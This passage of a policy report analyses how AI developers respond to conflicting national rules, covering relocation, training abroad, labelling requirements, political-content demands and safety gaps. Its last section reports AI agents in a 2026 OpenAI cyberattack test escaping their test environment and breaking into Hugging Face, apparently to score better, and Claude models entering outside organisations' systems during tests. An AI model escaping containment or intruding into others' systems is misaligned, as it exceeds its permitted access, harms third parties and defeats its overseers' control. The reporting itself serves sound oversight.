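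A regulator that can also close its market raises the expected cost of evasion. In the original example, a 5 percent chance of losing a year's EU revenue of €2 billion would add €100 million to that cost, compared with €60 million from the fine. In South Korea, the expected fine, *pF*, is close to zero even if detection is certain.

Real developers cannot make this calculation precisely. Nobody knows *p* for a new regulator, authorities seldom impose the maximum fine, and a careful developer would pay for much of the testing anyway. The three-step game also leaves out the option of disobeying without moving, which the inequality covers when *M* is zero. Some providers took this option by publishing no training summary in the year before the Commission could fine them. Because *p* was also effectively zero, they had no need to move abroad.

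### Withholding or delaying a product

A developer that keeps a model off the EU market avoids every duty that starts when it offers the model there. It still has duties for its older products on sale in the EU and for its work at home. A large developer covered by California's law must publish a safety framework whether or not its newest model is available in the EU.

When a developer withholds a product from a country, the regulator may not need to respond, since the product cannot directly harm users there. If the government wants the product, it can publish clearer guidance, review products faster or soften the law. Companies know this, and Lancieri and colleagues treat withholding partly as a threat that companies make while lobbying.

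Their examples are Apple and Meta, which kept new AI products out of Europe in 2024 because of what Meta called the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". These cases are weak evidence about AI safety rules, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to let rival products work with their own. Meta was in dispute with data protection authorities over its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. In spring 2025, Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones and Meta launched a limited version of its assistant in the EU. European regulation as a whole probably delayed both companies, but neither gave up the market.

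Threats to leave are even weaker evidence. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if the coming rules proved too burdensome. OpenAI stayed and later signed the EU's Code of Practice.

A delay required by law can look the same from outside as one the company chose. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that Baidu held back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while Chinese regulators completed a security assessment. Baidu was complying with the rules, since the assessment was meant to keep the service from the public until officials had checked it. A count of late launches would still group Baidu with Apple.

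### Moving the company

A company that moves its headquarters can escape rules that depend on its nationality or place of registration, but not rules that depend on where it sells, such as the EU's duties for foreign providers. The country it leaves can also control what it transfers abroad, including technology, data and ownership.

The best-documented case is Manus, a start-up founded in Beijing whose AI agent carries out multi-step tasks. In 2025 its founders replaced a structure centred on Beijing with a holding company in the Cayman Islands and an operating company in Singapore, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). They kept about 40 core engineers out of 120 employees. The change was less sudden than it looked, because the Singapore parent had existed since August 2023, according to TechNode's *Manus trims China team, relocates core staff to Singapore headquarters*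 (2025).

When the Chinese developer Manus left China, it probably wanted to avoid American rules more than Chinese ones. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have prohibited American investors from funding certain advanced AI ventures in China or required them to notify the government first (Entrepreneur, *Singapore-Based Manus Is Independent Again*). Manus had raised $75 million in a round led by the Californian firm Benchmark, and the Treasury was reviewing the investment. UTS writes that the founders restructured the company to avoid this kind of scrutiny and to make a multi-billion-dollar sale possible. Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) adds that the company wanted to use American language models such as Claude.

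Access to advanced chips is a more doubtful motive. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) suggests that becoming Singaporean could have helped Manus obtain processors under US export controls. Malay Mail (2025) reported that Manus denied chips had anything to do with the move and said it did not develop large language models. The denial is plausible because Manus builds on other developers' models. None of these accounts names China's rules on generative AI as a reason for the move.

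Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus for a reported $2 billion. It promised that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would close its operations in China. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced a review on 8 January 2026. The ministry pointed to the laws on outward investment, technology exports and data transfers, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), and the duties under those laws still applied after Manus moved to Singapore.

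On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, announced a ban on the acquisition and ordered the companies to reverse it. The authorities had also barred the two co-founders from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report that Gordon cites. The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block* explains that China claimed jurisdiction because Manus still had enough connection to the country through its founders, the origins of its technology, its data or its know-how. A test this broad could apply to almost any company with Chinese founders, wherever they register it.

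The companies complied. In August, Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) announced a return to independence and the deletion of some users' data from the period since the acquisition, which the company attributed to regulatory requirements in "specific jurisdictions". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* that Manus has been independent again since 1 September and is hiring a team to build products for the Chinese market. Manus has since raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped*, which relays CNBC.

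China blocked Manus's sale to Meta but not its move to Singapore. Manus had worked from there for about half a year before the deal prompted a public review, and it could keep serving foreign users afterwards. The order still made similar plans riskier for others. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on Chinese founders and investors who had relied on the "Singapore strategy". Gordon expects that some founders may now start their companies abroad, which would leave Beijing with no relocation to investigate and perhaps fewer AI companies.

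### Training the model elsewhere

Developers can train AI models almost anywhere with enough chips and electricity, including in places where some of their home country's laws don't apply. Copyright is the clearest example, because each country's copyright law generally covers only acts on its own territory. A developer that trains a model by copying books or photographs onto servers abroad may therefore escape liability in its home country and still offer the model there.

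Google moved activity in this way for Google Books before the issue arose for AI. It scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair use doctrine. Lancieri and colleagues explain that Europeans could use the service, but the scanning, which might have infringed European copyright, took place outside Europe. They compare the scanning to training an AI model and the display of short extracts to deploying one.

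The English case *Getty Images v Stability AI* tested the same division for an AI model. Getty, a picture agency, accused Stability AI of using millions of its photographs without permission to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025 because the model does not store the photographs, and Getty received permission to appeal.

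A company based in London could therefore supply its model in Britain without an English court deciding whether the training was lawful. But the case does not show that Stability trained abroad to avoid British law, since a developer looking only for cheap and plentiful computing could easily have made the same choice. In a submission on British copyright law that Abiri quotes, OpenAI told the government that companies choose training locations by "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". OpenAI was arguing for a more permissive law, so it had a reason to stress the two regulatory factors.

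A regulator can respond by attaching conditions to the sale. The EU, for example, requires model providers to have a policy for complying with its copyright law, and the preamble to the AI Act extends this requirement to models trained in other countries. However, the preamble is not binding, and Lancieri and colleagues consider it an open question whether EU copyright law covers training abroad. If it does not, a provider could meet the policy requirement even though EU copyright law did not apply to its training.

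Duties that apply to the finished model are harder to avoid by moving training elsewhere. A model with systemic risk that is trained in Texas and sold in France still needs the EU's risk assessment and adversarial testing. California's law is triggered by training but applies to developers wherever they are based, so moving the computers to Nevada would not help a company avoid it either.

### Serving users from abroad

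A developer can offer its service in a country over the internet while keeping its staff, servers and bank accounts elsewhere. The EU and China both claim authority over foreign services, so this does little to free a developer from their rules, but it makes those rules harder to enforce. Officials cannot walk into a data centre in another country, and a company without local assets can ignore a fine as long as it does not care about losing the market.

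Lancieri and colleagues' older example is online gambling, whose operators have long served players in countries that prohibit it. Governments can block the websites, but blocking is difficult and can have side effects, such as having to centralise internet access. China has already accepted those drawbacks for other reasons, so it can block a foreign AI service more easily than most states. The local representatives that the EU and South Korea require do not give officials control of the servers.

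The chance of detection varies with the kind of service. Airbnb cannot easily hide from city officials, because its business depends on advertising where the homes are. A chatbot with millions of users is just as visible. A foreign model inside another company's accounting software is much harder to notice, and the customer may never learn which model is answering. Regulators can address that case through the local company, for example by requiring it to know and record whose model it uses.

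Serving users from abroad is, on its own, poor evidence that a developer is trying to escape their country's rules. Most countries have no frontier developer, so most people who use a leading model use a foreign service, and its developer would have served them from abroad even if their country had no AI law.

### Releasing the weights

A developer can avoid duties that fall on service operators by publishing a model's weights and leaving others to run it. Under China's Interim Measures, a company that builds a public chatbot on a foreign open model must file the chatbot with regulators and control its content, while the foreign developer operates nothing in China. In the EU, an open licence also exempts the developer from some documentation requirements, but not from the duties for systemic risk.

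A developer can publish a model's weights but refuse to license them in a particular jurisdiction. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, anyone could download the weights, but Meta did not license the versions that process images to people or companies based in the EU. This limited what European developers could lawfully do with those versions far more than it limited European users' exposure to them, because Europeans could still use products that companies elsewhere had built with them.

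The regulator has to act early. It can require developers to test a model before publishing its weights, ask hosting sites to remove the weights, and impose duties on companies that use the model. None of these measures would stop a person who already has the weights and works in private.

Developers usually have more obvious reasons to release a model's weights than avoiding regulation. Releasing them attracts users and outside programmers, and it can weaken competitors that charge for access. There is no well-known case of a developer releasing weights mainly to escape a law, so the practice matters more for its effect on regulators than as evidence that developers are trying to escape regulation.

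### Measured evidence from banking and mobile apps

Individual cases cannot show how strongly companies respond to rules in general. Nobody has yet measured this well for AI, but studies of older industries give some idea.

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) found in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* that banks sent more money to countries with fewer restrictions. They studied flows from 26 countries to about 120 others in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. For each pair of countries, they compared the flows with differences in bank regulation, such as capital requirements and limits on what banks may do, while allowing for other influences on lending.

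The effect was significantly stronger when the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well. Lax rules alone did not attract large sums. If AI developers behave similarly, they will choose a country with reliable courts, power and engineers, and lighter rules for the activity in question, over the least governed country they can find. A fragmented world of capable regimes would have many such countries. The comparison has limits, because a developer cannot move a data centre or a research team as quickly as a bank can transfer money.

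*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) studied apps leaving the market rather than developers moving elsewhere. It used data on 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019 to measure the effects of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. The paper found that the law led about a third of available apps to exit and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, it estimated that the law reduced total app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

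These are large effects from a law that many companies outside Europe also had to obey. But the law applied to the whole store all at once, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes at the time, and the long-run figures depend on the model's assumptions. The study also does not put a value on the privacy users gained. If an app disappeared because its developer could not justify collecting users' data, its removal may be a success for the law.

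The result probably applies more to small AI companies than to frontier developers. Many apps earn little or nothing, so even a modest compliance cost can exceed what a market is worth to their makers. For a developer with billions in European revenue, the same cost is a small part of *R*. Strict rules could reduce the number of small providers in a country while the developers of the most capable models stay.

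### Whether strict rules drive developers away

Companies and their associations often claim that regulation will send AI development elsewhere. Abiri collects several examples. OpenAI warned the US government that regulatory arbitrage would favour places with little oversight. Tech Nation, a British network for start-ups, told Parliament that 43 percent of British founders in its survey were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad.

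The survey is weaker support than it appears. Founders can consider a move without committing to one, and Tech Nation's own evidence cited shortages of specialised talent and of capital for growing companies. A founder who leaves London because American investors have more money would also leave under a lighter AI law.

Abiri replies that the choice between safety and innovation is largely false, drawing partly on the legal scholar Anu Bradford. She attributes Europe's technological lag mainly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets, though she accepts that digital regulation has real compliance costs, especially for smaller firms. Her argument fits the case of Manus well, because investment and a lucrative sale mattered more than any AI rule in the country the company left.

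Some of the other evidence in the reply is less convincing. Abiri cites a "sandbox" run by Britain's financial regulator, where companies test new products under supervision. Companies that completed their tests received 6.6 times more investment than their peers. However, the regulator chooses which companies to admit, and those that finish are likely to be the better ones, so the sandbox cannot have caused all of that difference. A separate study of the same scheme found a more believable 15 percent increase in funding for participants. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, not AI.

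Abiri's reply also does not fully address the companies' claim. Abiri mostly argues that good regulation does not slow innovation, while the companies warn about where it will happen. Both could be right, since a country's rules might improve its AI industry overall and still lead one important developer to train its next model somewhere else.

So far, there is little evidence that strict AI rules cause developers to leave. OpenAI and Google signed the EU's code, Apple and Meta later released their delayed products there, and Manus moved mainly for other reasons. There is better evidence, from Google Books and the banking study, that companies rearrange particular activities when the saving is large. This is also more relevant to a world of strict regimes, because a developer can keep its headquarters and customers where they are and move only the activity that a rule covers.

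Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do harm, citing the US banking reforms after the 2008 crisis, whose compliance costs exceeded $50 billion a year and fell hardest on small banks. Because these costs depend partly on how rules are designed, regulators have some control over *C* as well as over the fine and the chance of detection. After Baidu's six-month wait, most of the leading Chinese language models passed the filing process within weeks once officials had standardised the documents, according to Abiri.

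## What happens when two regimes make conflicting demands

A developer that stays in several strict markets has to obey all of their rules. Some differences between the rules only create extra paperwork, while others prevent the developer from selling the same product everywhere. Two regimes make *conflicting demands* when no single product or action can satisfy both. Such conflicts seem less common than the differences between laws suggest, because one design can often satisfy two very different rules.

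### Three ways in which rules can differ

Each regime permits some of the designs a product could have, where a design includes the product's model, filters, labels and records. The developer can sell one product in both places only if at least one design is legal under both regimes.

Two regimes duplicate each other's duties if they require the same or nearly the same things. The EU and California, for example, both expect developers of the largest models to assess many of the same risks. A developer could reuse much of its analysis and would mainly have to present it twice.

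If the sets differ but overlap, the duties are different but compatible. Sometimes one set lies inside the other. For example, a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents also meets California's longer usual deadline. More often, each regime requires something the other doesn't, so neither is stricter overall and the developer needs a design that meets both sets of requirements.

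The regimes' duties conflict if no design is lawful under all of them. A third regime can make a global product impossible even when every pair of regimes is compatible. Suppose the first permits designs 1 and 2, the second permits 2 and 3, and the third permits 1 and 3. Any two regimes permit a common design, but no design is lawful under all three, so a lawyer who compared the laws only in pairs would miss the conflict.

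These definitions depend on what counts as one product. A chatbot could detect each user's country and apply that country's rules. If such a chatbot counted as one product, hardly any demands on products would conflict. Here, a product counts as one only if it behaves the same way for all users, so a chatbot that switches between national rules counts as several versions.

### Labels on AI-generated content

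China and the EU both require marks on AI-generated content. China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and the EU's on 2 August 2026. According to Legal 500, however, generative systems already on the EU market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty.

The Chinese rules, available in English as AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), require service providers to label every AI-generated file in its *metadata*, the descriptive information stored with it. They require a visible or audible label only where the content might mislead the public.

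A mandatory national standard sets out the details, which Geopolitechs translates in *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. The lettering on an image must be at least 5 percent as high as the image's shortest side. The text must refer both to AI and to generation or synthesis. An "AIGC" field in the metadata records who produced the content and gives it a reference number.

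Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated output so that software can detect it. *Deployers*, the people and organisations that use an AI system professionally, must tell the public when content is a *deepfake*, a realistic AI-generated image, recording or video that people could mistake for an authentic one.

The Act does not prescribe a marking technique, and the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commission's guidelines let providers use one or several. But signatories to a voluntary code, separate from the one for general-purpose models, add both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself to most content that people share online. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page describes the code as a way to demonstrate compliance without adding to the Act's obligations.

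| | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| **Metadata** | "AIGC" field in every file | Signed metadata under the code |
| **Hidden watermark** | Optional | Expected under the code |
| **Visible label on an image** | Where the image might mislead the public | On deepfakes |
| **Label on a video** | At the start, for at least two seconds | On deepfakes; under the code, at the start, after interruptions and at regular intervals |
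| **Label on audio** | A spoken notice, or the Morse code rhythm for "AI" | On deepfakes; under the code, a spoken notice in plain language |

One product could meet all these requirements, because neither regime forbids the extra marks that the other requires. For a fake recording of a politician, the Morse rhythm would satisfy only the Chinese standard, but a spoken notice in a language the audience understands would satisfy both. A video label that appears for two seconds at the start is enough in China but not under the EU code, so the developer would repeat it.

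The two kinds of metadata can probably share a file as well. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI generated synthetic image content* reports that China's guide for image files uses XMP, a common metadata format, with a set of Chinese fields. The news media's standards body IPTC (2026) believes that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) system is the only existing technology that meets the European code's description of signed metadata.

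C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how Content Credentials work. The software that creates an image records statements about it, such as the time, the tool's name and the use of a trained model. It combines these with a digital fingerprint computed from the content and signs the result with a private key. Anyone can later recompute the fingerprint, and a mismatch shows that someone has altered the file. The record is stored in its own container inside the file or in a separate file.

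This protection could cause trouble after an upload, because Chinese platforms must add their own name and a reference number to the metadata of AI-generated content. If the fingerprint covers that metadata, the addition would make the European check fail. A developer can write its own Chinese label before signing, but it cannot control what a platform does afterwards. A failed check would be a technical nuisance more than a legal conflict, since the file met both regimes' rules when the developer delivered it.

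Companies may build separate versions even where one product would be lawful. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study of the first ten months of the Chinese rules, compares several ByteDance services. In China, the image and video generator Dreamina puts visible watermarks on free users' files but not on paying users' files. The rules allow this if the provider explains the user's duty to label the content and keeps records for at least six months. Seedance 2.0, which serves users abroad, leaves visible watermarks off by default. The difference suggests that ByteDance makes separate versions because customers dislike visible watermarks, whether or not the laws conflict.

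### Political content

China's requirement that public AI services uphold "core socialist values" comes closer to conflicting with American rules, but only for models that the US government buys. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, told them in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) to write two principles into their contracts for language models. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and give priority to historical accuracy. Its developer must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Department of Energy (2026) repeated the instruction in its procurement guidance in May.

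If a user asks about the Chinese army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, a full answer would probably get the service into trouble with Chinese regulators, while an evasive or false one would break the American principles. The service could decline to answer and tell the user that Chinese rules are the reason, which might fall under the American exception for judgments that users can see. But a Chinese regulator probably wouldn't accept such a notice, and an American agency probably wouldn't buy such a service. The two demands therefore conflict in practice, although this can't be proved from the wording alone, because the Chinese measures prohibit broad categories of content and do not list forbidden historical subjects.

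The conflict affects few companies because the American principles apply only to models that agencies buy. A developer can sell a restricted version in China and a different one to American agencies. Under Vought's memorandum, an agency that wants more information may ask whether a developer changed its model to comply with foreign regulation, but such a change does not automatically disqualify the model. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

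A proposed contract clause went further. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other federal agencies, published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft that required contractors to disclose such changes and to use only American AI systems. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the agency published a revision on 17 June after strong criticism from industry. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* explains that the revision replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to favour models from American companies free of foreign control. The ban would have closed a market to Chinese developers however they designed their models, so it would not have been a conflict between design rules.

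EU rules are compatible with either side on this point. The AI Act does not require a chatbot to answer political questions or remain neutral, so a developer could offer its Chinese version in Europe. If the model carried systemic risk, the developer would have to consider the effect on fundamental rights.

So far, the texts do not show a conflict between European rules against discrimination and the American principles, although the GSA's first draft gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. Measuring whether a model treats groups differently does not put an ideology into it, and Vought lists the results of developers' own bias tests among the things an agency may request. A conflict would arise only if a European authority ordered a specific change that American officials considered ideological.

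### Records that one state demands and another keeps at home

Regulators need records to check what developers tell them, but other countries' laws may restrict the export of those records. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese developer that offers a model in Europe must also answer document requests from the EU's AI Office.

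These duties are compatible in most cases. A provider's representative in the EU must keep a copy of the model's technical documentation, so the most basic records should already be in Europe when the AI Office asks for them. A conflict could arise if the office requests something that exists only in China, such as detailed logs of a training run. Even then, the provider could satisfy both regimes unless the Chinese law treats the AI Office as a law enforcement body, which is not certain, and officials in Beijing refuse to permit the transfer.

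European law also restricts data exports. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) cites the €290 million fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber for sending European drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards. A Chinese inspection doesn't have to create the same problem for a European developer with a service in China, because the developer can explain where its training data came from, as the Chinese measures require, without handing over the personal data.

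A stricter demand could leave a developer less room to satisfy both regimes. The United States restricts transfers of sensitive data about Americans to countries it considers hostile, including China. If a Chinese inspector insisted on seeing such data, an American developer would probably have to refuse or leave the market. The developer would be wiser to keep the data out of its Chinese service from the start.

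### Incident reports and state secrets

Reporting duties mostly duplicate one another. Under the GSA's first draft, a contractor would have had 72 hours to report a security incident to American authorities. If the incident were serious and involved a model with systemic risk, the provider would also have to report it to EU authorities, but it could use most of the same text in both reports.

The evidence behind the report might be harder to share. The draft classed the logs of an agency's AI system as government data, which the contractor could not take outside agreed premises without the agency's written consent. A developer could tell the EU that an incident had happened, but it might need American permission to share the logs showing how. A description without logs would satisfy both sides if European officials accepted it.

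Rules on reporting software vulnerabilities also differ between China and the EU. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a security flaw to the government within two days of learning about it. It also bars people who search for flaws from giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to send European authorities an early warning within 24 hours if attackers are exploiting a flaw.

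A company that sells its own product in both China and Europe can send both reports. A Chinese security researcher who finds a flaw in somebody else's product is allowed to tell the maker but not a European authority, which isn't a conflict because the European duty to report falls on the maker. The rules might conflict when a Chinese company sells a product in Europe and discovers that attackers are exploiting another firm's component inside it. The company would have to warn European authorities about the flaw in its product, but the Chinese rule might restrict what it can tell them about the component.

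Secrecy laws can let a developer comply with both regimes only in a way that is worse for safety. Suppose an American developer works with its government to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and the government classifies the results. The developer cannot lawfully give them to the EU's AI Office, which expects an assessment of the same risk. It can run a separate test without classified information and report that instead. This satisfies both regimes, but European officials get weaker evidence about the danger. If they demanded the classified results, the developer could not comply with both regimes.

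### One product, several versions or withdrawal

A developer facing different rules can sell one product that meets all of them, build a version for each market, or leave some markets. Following the strictest rule everywhere achieves the first option only when any design that meets that rule also meets the others. Labeling requirements in China and Europe don't satisfy this condition, so a developer selling one product in both markets would have to combine them.

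Suppose a developer sells in three markets and releases one major model a year (all figures here are invented). It spends €30 million on testing the base model. Selling a single product with every label and political restriction would reduce its profit by €50 million, because customers in two of the markets dislike them. The developer could avoid that loss by making two extra versions, each costing €8 million to build and maintain. It would also have to repeat some tests for each extra version, which would cost €12 million per version, or €30 million if regulators demanded the full set again.

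| Annual cost in € million | One product | Three versions, some tests repeated | Three versions, all tests repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the base model | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Building two extra versions | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Repeating tests | 0 | 24 | 60 |
| Lost profit | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **80** | **70** | **106** |

With *n* markets, versions are cheaper when

(*n* − 1)(*b* + *s*) < *L*

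where *b* is the cost of building an extra version, *s* is the cost of repeating its tests and *L* is the profit lost by selling one product. In this example, the two approaches cost the same when *s* is €17 million.

More frequent releases favour a single product. With two major models a year, the developer would pay for the base tests and the repeated tests twice. One product would cost €110 million and three versions €124 million, if the cost of building and maintaining them stayed the same.

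The developer could also skip the repeated tests. With one release a year, three versions would then cost €46 million, the lowest total of all. Customers cannot easily see whether a company has done these tests, so without a legal requirement the company may be tempted to skip them.

If no single product can satisfy both regimes, the developer has to build a separate version for each market or withdraw from one. In this example, it would leave a market that earned less than the €20 million that market's version costs. A large developer would usually stay, but a small one might not.

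### What companies really pay

Reliable measurements of these costs are scarce. The Völkerrechtsblog article, by the law student Aryan Sharma, argues that large companies can afford separate compliance teams, while medium-sized ones must limit where they operate or accept legal risks. This is plausible, but the article gives no figures for compliance costs. Uber's fine doesn't provide one either, because it was a penalty for breaking a rule.

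In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) call for "regulatory interoperability", or deliberate overlap and consistency between rules. They expect it to help trade and make it easier for new companies to enter markets. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, funded the report. The authors declare no conflicts of interest, but Google sells AI services in many countries and would save money if those countries' rules were more alike. The definition is useful regardless of who funded it, but it does not measure the savings.

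A good estimate of the cost of fragmentation would exclude the cost of regulation itself. Even under a single worldwide law, a developer would have to test its models and document the risks. Fragmentation adds only the cost of repeated work, product changes for particular markets and lost sales that result from differences between the rules. Companies have an interest in quoting totals for all AI compliance, which would overstate the cost of fragmentation.

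### Whether separate versions weaken safety

Critics of fragmentation argue that separate versions make AI less safe. Testers have to divide their time among more products, engineers have to make every fix several times, and a good test result for one version may not hold for another. Developers can reply that the versions often share one base model and differ only in their filters, so most safety work applies to all of them.

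The reply is right about one important group of tests, those that measure what a model can do without safeguards, such as writing malware or planning dangerous laboratory work. If versions have the same weights and tools, the developer needs to run these tests only once, because an outer filter that blocks answers does not give the model knowledge it lacks.

The developer has to test the safeguards in each version separately by trying to get around them, because filters, built-in instructions and users' languages vary. A request that a filter recognises in English might get past it in Korean. Vought accepts that agencies will sometimes need test results in several languages. The developer should also check whether political filters block useful safety information. A filter that blocks discussion of protests, for example, might stop a user from learning how to treat exposure to tear gas.

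Watermarks need their own tests. *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) points out that neither the EU nor China requires developers to check whether watermark detection works equally well across languages and kinds of cultural content. The EU code calls for watermarks in plain text of more than 200 *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model processes, even though detection is less reliable in plain text. A developer that tested detection only in English could not be confident that it works as well in French or Chinese.

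If an agent can use different tools in different markets, the developer must retest what it might do with them. If the developer creates a version by further training, the weights change and some of the original capability tests no longer apply. The company in the sketch of 2030 trained a separate variant for the Pacific bloc, so it could not claim that only the filters differed. Further training can weaken safeguards even if it is meant only to change how a model discusses public affairs.

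Filters can also provide much of a product's protection against misuse. The GSA's first draft would have prohibited an AI system from refusing a government request because of the company's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the company to retrain the model. A developer might have responded by removing some refusals from its government version and keeping them elsewhere. The two versions would have had the same base model but different protection against misuse.

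Separate versions can have safety benefits too. A faulty filter in one market need not affect the others, and a local team may notice dangerous uses that testers elsewhere would miss. The overall effect on safety depends mostly on whether the developer repeats the necessary tests and keeps every version up to date.

Regulators also cannot assume that people will use the version intended for them. OCPL reports that users in China can reach ByteDance's overseas service through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. A Chinese regulator could inspect the domestic version thoroughly and still know little about the overseas version that some Chinese citizens use.

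## Why frontier risks escape regimes that are each enforced

Even without moving its offices or servers, a developer can obey every rule in every market where it sells and still do some of its most hazardous work under no rule at all. Most AI rules apply to products, but a frontier model can cause harm months before it becomes a product, and copies of it can cause harm long after its developer has lost control of them. Either situation can leave a *safety gap*, a hazard that no applicable and enforced rule requires anyone to control. Some safety gaps exist because states do not coordinate. Others result from defects in national laws, which a treaty that copied those laws would reproduce.

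### From training to copying

Suppose a large American company trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, tests it, lets its own engineers use it, offers it to the public in several countries, and publishes the weights a year later. The training run exceeds both the European and Californian thresholds.

California's SB 53 applies as soon as such a run starts. In the EU, Article 52 of the AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends. But the Act defines a model's provider as a company that puts it on the market, so a company with no plans to do so may not have to notify the Commission. China's Interim Measures do not apply yet, because Article 2 exempts developers that offer nothing to the public in mainland China.

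Then the company tests the model. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the law should respect scientific freedom and not undermine research. The exclusion is sensible for most AI work, since a university group with a small prototype endangers nobody and could not afford the paperwork. But it applies whatever a model can do, so it also covers a frontier developer checking whether its newest model can break into computer networks.

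A company's engineers may use a model long before any customer does. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 six months before the public did, according to Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). Pistillo focuses especially on models that help design their own, more capable successors, because this can happen entirely inside the company. SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

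The AI Act has no such provision, and Pistillo considers the question open. He finds several ways to argue that the Act applies anyway. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use in the Union", organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and systems whose output is used in the EU. On this reading, coverage could depend on where the developer's staff work, so a system might be covered if an engineer in Dublin relied on its output but not if only engineers in San Francisco did. Apollo Research, which published the memorandum, reads Article 2(8) as excluding only the period before any deployment, internal or external.

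Recital 97 of the preamble offers an argument for the other side. It exempts a provider's own model from the duties for models if the provider uses it only for internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to a product for others. A developer could more easily claim this exemption for a model that summarises meetings than for one that writes the code of a commercial product.

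All three regimes apply once the company offers the model to the public in their territory. By then, many of the tests that could have gone wrong are over.

| Stage | EU's AI Act | China's Interim Measures | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Notification, if the company will put the model on the EU market | No duties | Published safety framework |
| **Internal testing** | Disputed | No duties | Framework applies, but few incidents are reportable |
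| **Internal use** | Disputed | No duties | Developer must manage catastrophic risk |
| **Public release** | Full duties | Assessment and filing for most public chatbots | Report on the new model |
| **Copying of published weights** | Duties on companies that sell products built on a copy | Duties on public services built on a copy | Few duties on those who copy |

Military use can escape the rules at every stage. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers systems, so the Act's duties for a general-purpose model still apply if the model is also sold to civilians. China's Interim Measures don't need a military exclusion, because an army's private system is not a service to the public. Governments left this gap on purpose, and any one of them could regulate its own forces without waiting for the others.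 A treaty would close the gap only if its members wanted that, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI also leaves out national defence.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, some of the company's agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that more than 700 agents took part, apparently to do better on the test. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions and found that the intrusion had not affected other customers' models or datasets.

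Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations, or about one per 47,000 runs. Large developers carry out so many runs that even a low rate could produce many incidents, and a review can find only those that left recognisable traces.

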